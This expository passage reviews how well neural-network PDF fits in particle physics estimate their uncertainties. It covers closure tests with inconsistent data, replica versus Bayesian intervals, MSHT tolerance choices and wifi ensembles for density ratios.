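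Barontini, Costantini and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the faithfulness of PDF uncertainties in the presence of inconsistent data*, simulated 25 data sets and trained 100 replicas on each. They used a refined version of R that compares errors with the replica spread along independent combinations of the predicted rates. In three versions of the test with correctly described data, R was about 0.9, and one-sigma intervals contained the truth 72%, 74% and 75% of the time, each with an uncertainty of about 2 percentage points. Earlier NNPDF tests found a ratio of 1 within uncertainty, but the older measure overweighted small data sets.

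The error bars are therefore slightly too wide on average. A likely reason is that the spread across single networks includes the full training variance, while the prediction averages 100 networks and so has only a hundredth of it. If this were the only cause, an R of 0.9 would mean that training variance is about a fifth of the replica variance.

These results are good compared with most of the confidence interval simulations described earlier, but they are averages over many combinations of rates. With only 25 data sets, the coverage for any single combination would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. To keep the calculation stable, Barontini and colleagues also discard the combinations with the smallest spread, which together contain at most 1% of the variance. The test could miss overconfidence in those combinations.

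A closure test can also reveal problems in a fit's details. *A Determination of α_s(m_Z)* (2025) applied one to an estimate of the strong coupling constant, which sets the strength of the force between quarks. Averaging the estimates over N simulated experiments reduces their random error by a factor of √N, so even a small systematic error becomes detectable. The test exposed two possible sources of bias: the treatment of errors proportional to the measured value, and the requirement that certain quantities be positive.

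### When the experiments understate their errors

Real experiments sometimes miss a source of error. Barontini and colleagues imitated this by generating noise from the correct covariance matrix but fitting with one in which they multiplied some of the correlated errors by a factor λ. The fit uses the correct errors at λ = 1 and ignores the affected correlated errors at λ = 0. The table shows the coverage of one-sigma intervals.

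| Data with understated errors | Share of fitted data | λ = 1 | λ = 0.4 (jets: 0.33) | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron–proton collisions at the HERA collider | 860 of 2,576 | 72% | 64% | 52% |
| One data set on pairs of electrons or muons | 48 of 3,772 | 74% | 69% | 63% |
| One data set on jets (sprays of particles) | 171 of 3,793 | 75% | 70% | 45% |

Barontini and colleagues conclude that the networks generally correct for the inconsistency unless it is extreme. The other data constrain the same PDFs, which limits the effect of the inconsistency. Coverage still falls by 5 to 8 percentage points at intermediate values of λ, and it stays near 68% partly because it started above that level.

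Coverage also failed much more severely for some predictions than the averages indicate. In the jet test at λ = 0, R was 2.5 overall, which would mean 31% coverage if the errors were understated by the same factor everywhere. Measured coverage was 45%, so the worst errors are probably concentrated in some predictions. For the production rate of top-quark pairs, which depends strongly on the gluon PDF, the errors were five to six times the predicted uncertainty. The top-quark measurements were not in the fit, so a user could not have learned of these errors from good coverage elsewhere.

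Nobody can compute R for real data, because the truth is unknown. Barontini and colleagues instead look for data sets that the fit describes unusually badly. For each one, they repeat the fit, giving that data set as much weight as all the others combined. If the new fit still describes it badly, or describes another data set much worse than before, they classify the reweighted data set as inconsistent.

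### Do replicas give the right uncertainty?

Many physicists treat the replicas as draws from a Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution of the parameters given the data and a prior. Costantini, Madigan and colleagues (2024), in *A critical study of the Monte Carlo replica method*, prove that this is correct for linear models with a sufficiently wide uniform prior, but not in general. PDF fits are nonlinear because a network's output is nonlinear in its weights and because the predictions for proton–proton collisions multiply PDFs together. *Determination of proton PDF uncertainties with Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2025) points out that the second reason applies however the PDFs are represented.

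Costantini and colleagues isolated the second effect in a simplified fit of three PDFs, each defined by its values at 12 points. They used artificial data and no neural network.

- With electron–proton and similar data only, where predictions are linear in the PDFs, replica and Bayesian uncertainties agreed almost perfectly.
- With proton–proton data only, the replica uncertainty for gluons at x ≈ 0.0005 was 90% smaller than the Bayesian one.
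- With both kinds of data, the largest reduction was about 60%, again for gluons at small x. At medium and large x, the methods agreed well.

They stress that the size of any disagreement in a realistic PDF fit is unknown. They compared the replicas only with Bayesian intervals, and disagreement with those intervals does not necessarily mean poor coverage.

Suppose a theory predicts a rate of c², with c not negative, and an experiment measures the rate as −1 after subtracting background, with a standard error of 1. About 84% of the replica measurements simulated around −1 are negative, and the best fit to each of these is c = 0. The middle 68% of the replica fits therefore contains only c = 0, while a Bayesian calculation with a flat prior gives an interval from 0 to about 0.57.

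The replica interval has exactly the right coverage for any positive c, even though it looks absurd. For a measurement y, it runs from √(y − 1) to √(y + 1), with negative numbers under the root replaced by zero. It contains c whenever y is within one standard error of c², which happens 68% of the time. This result does not carry over to fits with many parameters or to intervals based on the replicas' standard deviation.

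Costantini (2026), in *Propagating data noise through the fit*, derives an approximate formula for the disagreement. Let J contain the derivatives of the predictions with respect to the parameters, rᵢ the difference between prediction i and its measurement, and Hᵢ the second derivatives of that prediction. For independent errors with variance σ², the covariance matrices of the parameters are

replicas: σ²A⁻¹JᵀJA⁻¹, Bayesian: σ²A⁻¹, where A = JᵀJ + Σ rᵢHᵢ.

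The replica and Bayesian standard errors agree if the model is linear, which makes every Hᵢ zero, or if it fits the data closely. Otherwise either one can be larger. In one of Costantini's examples, the theory predicts a point on a circle, and the parameter is that point's angle. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and the measured point lies at a distance of 2 from the centre, with an error of 0.1 in each direction. The replica standard error of the angle is 0.1/2 = 0.05 radians, and the Bayesian one is 0.1/√2 ≈ 0.07 radians. If repeated measurements scattered around a point at that distance, the fitted angle would have a standard deviation of 0.05 radians, so the replicas would describe the sampling variation correctly.

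This is expected because the replica formula has the same form as H⁻¹VH⁻¹, the limit that describes how fits of small, fixed-size networks vary across repeated data sets. The formula also needs similar conditions, including that every refit stays near the same isolated minimum. NNPDF stops training early and starts its networks from different random weights, and Costantini leaves applying the formula to a full NNPDF fit to future work.

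Other groups have also made this criticism. *Global Analysis of Nuclear Parton Distribution Functions using Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2026) warns that replicas may understate uncertainty, particularly where there are no data. However, in a related fit to real collisions, *AI-assisted modeling and Bayesian inference of unpolarized quark transverse momentum distributions* (2026) found the replica uncertainty larger for some parameters and the Bayesian uncertainty larger for others. The evidence therefore does not support a general claim that replicas are overconfident.

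NNPDF defends its method mainly with tests of the whole procedure. *Response to "Parton distributions need representative sampling"* (2022) answers a criticism of the collaboration's sampling by citing closure tests and "future tests". A future test fits only older data and checks whether later measurements agree with the predictions, allowing for both experimental and PDF uncertainty. It uses real data and can probe values of x that the older data did not cover. *Parton distribution functions and theory parameters* (2026), written from NNPDF's perspective, adds the results on inconsistent data as evidence that the uncertainties are robust.

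These tests measure coverage more directly than a comparison with Bayesian intervals does. But a closure test averaged over thousands of rates could miss a problem confined to gluons at small x, where Costantini and colleagues found the largest disagreement.

### Fits with a fixed formula

Other groups describe each PDF by a fixed formula with adjustable parameters. They find the uncertainty by moving the parameters away from the best fit until χ², the total squared error in units of the experimental uncertainty, rises by a chosen amount T². The textbook value for a one-sigma interval is T² = 1, but several groups use larger or more complicated tolerances, partly to allow for conflicts between data sets.

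*A Stress Test of Global PDF Fits* (2024) ran a closure test on the formula of one such group, MSHT. With T² = 1, the errors divided by their predicted uncertainties had a variance very close to 1, as they should. The uncertainties were much too large with T² = 10, which widens intervals by a factor of √10 and would raise the coverage of a correct one-sigma interval from 68% to 99.8%.

This does not mean that T² = 1 is right for real data. *Parton distribution functions and strong coupling constant* (2026), a later MSHT account, reports that MSHT's central values do not always lie within NNPDF's stated uncertainties. Both methods had passed closure tests, so passing one does not ensure that the error bars cover the difference between two reasonable methods. A larger tolerance can be sensible in a real fit even if it seems unnecessary in a simulation with perfect data.

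### What a closure test takes for granted

In an ordinary closure test, the theory used to predict the rates is exact, the noise is normal, and the fit uses the noise's true covariance. Barontini and colleagues relaxed the covariance assumption, but only for some data. If the predictions used to fit real data omit a physical effect, the parton distribution functions may absorb the error, and more simulations of the same kind would not reveal that error.

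The choice of true function is another limitation. Barontini and colleagues used a single NNPDF replica, which has more structure than the average of many replicas but still comes from the same kind of network as the fit. Such a function is probably easier for the fit to recover than an arbitrary one. Sluijterman and colleagues similarly found that coverage improved when they used a network instead of a random forest as the true function. The MSHT test was more demanding in this respect because it used an NNPDF result as the truth for a different kind of fit. *Precision QCD with the Electron-Ion Collider* (2026) calls for closure tests across different families of formulas and networks.

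The way networks train helps explain why coverage depends on the true function. Chiefa and colleagues studied a simplified NNPDF fit and found that the neural tangent kernel changes considerably at first and then becomes nearly constant. From then on, as in a very wide network, the fitted function is the sum of one part that depends on its starting point and another that depends on the data. The network quickly learns the components of the function with large kernel eigenvalues and hardly changes those with eigenvalues near zero. For the near-zero components, the replica spread depends on the networks' design and initialisation, not on the measurements. If the true function comes from a similar network, its components are likely to fall within that spread, but those of the real proton may not. Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2026), in *The proton structure one mode at a time*, extend the analysis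 to several PDFs and propose using it for stress tests with inconsistent data.

### Wifi ensembles

Another approach in particle physics restricts the uncertainty calculation to a part of the model that standard theory can handle. Benevedes and Thaler (2025), in *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with wᵢfᵢ Ensembles*, estimate how much more likely an observation x is under one distribution than under another. The ratio of the two densities, r(x), can help to distinguish particles or to measure a physical constant. They write

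log r(x) = w₀ + w₁f₁(x) + … + w_M f_M(x),

where the f's are neural networks and the w's are single numbers. The name "wifi" comes from the terms wᵢfᵢ. The method has four steps:

1. Train M networks, for example on bootstrap samples of the training data.
2. Freeze them, and fit only the numbers w to a separate data set.
3. Estimate the covariance matrix of the fitted w's from the first and second derivatives of the loss, with the sandwich formula H⁻¹VH⁻¹.
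4. Calculate the variance of log r(x) from this matrix and the values of the networks at x.

Bootstrap samples are used here only to make the networks different, and the error bar is not computed from the networks' spread. The loss in step 2 is convex in the w's, so it has no suboptimal local minima. Unless some networks duplicate each other, the fit has a single solution and the classical theory applies. In ordinary regression, the equivalent would be a linear regression with the networks' predictions as inputs.

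The theory requires some choice of w's to reproduce the true ratio. Benevedes and Thaler call a failure to meet this condition mismodelling, and their error bars do not include it. In practice, the mismodelling only has to be small compared with the standard error. This becomes harder to achieve as the fitting data set grows, because the standard error shrinks but the mismodelling of the frozen networks does not.

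Benevedes and Thaler first tested the method on two normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0.1 and −0.1, for which log r(x) is exactly 0.2x. They trained each ensemble ten times and, each time, refitted the w's to 300 new data sets with 25,000 observations from each distribution. Intervals from small ensembles covered the true value too rarely, but coverage was close to nominal with 16 networks. This fits the explanation that larger ensembles can reproduce the true ratio more closely.

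They also used the estimated ratio to find the share of observations that came from the first distribution in a mixed sample. Wifi ensembles of 16 networks had nearly correct coverage for shares from 1% to 50%, while intervals from equal-weight ensembles contained the true share too rarely. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of the new error bars, because the equal-weight intervals ignored all uncertainty in the ratio. But fitting the weights also improved the estimates. In a harder test on a simulated mixture of quark and gluon jets, the equal-weight ensemble's estimate of the quark share was clearly biased and the wifi ensemble's was not. Some of the fitted weights were negative.

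The jet test needed 32 networks, and training them on bootstrap samples worked well. Dividing the 20,000 training jets into 32 separate groups left only 625 for each network and gave clearly worse coverage, possibly because no combination of badly trained networks comes close enough to the true ratio.

Adding networks eventually causes a different problem, because the theory assumes that M is small compared with the amount of data. In the normal example with 32 networks, the estimated share had a bias about as large as its spread, and coverage fell. Subtracting an estimate of this bias largely restored coverage. Benevedes and Thaler identified suitable ensemble sizes by measuring coverage in simulations with known answers, which a user with one real data set cannot do directly.
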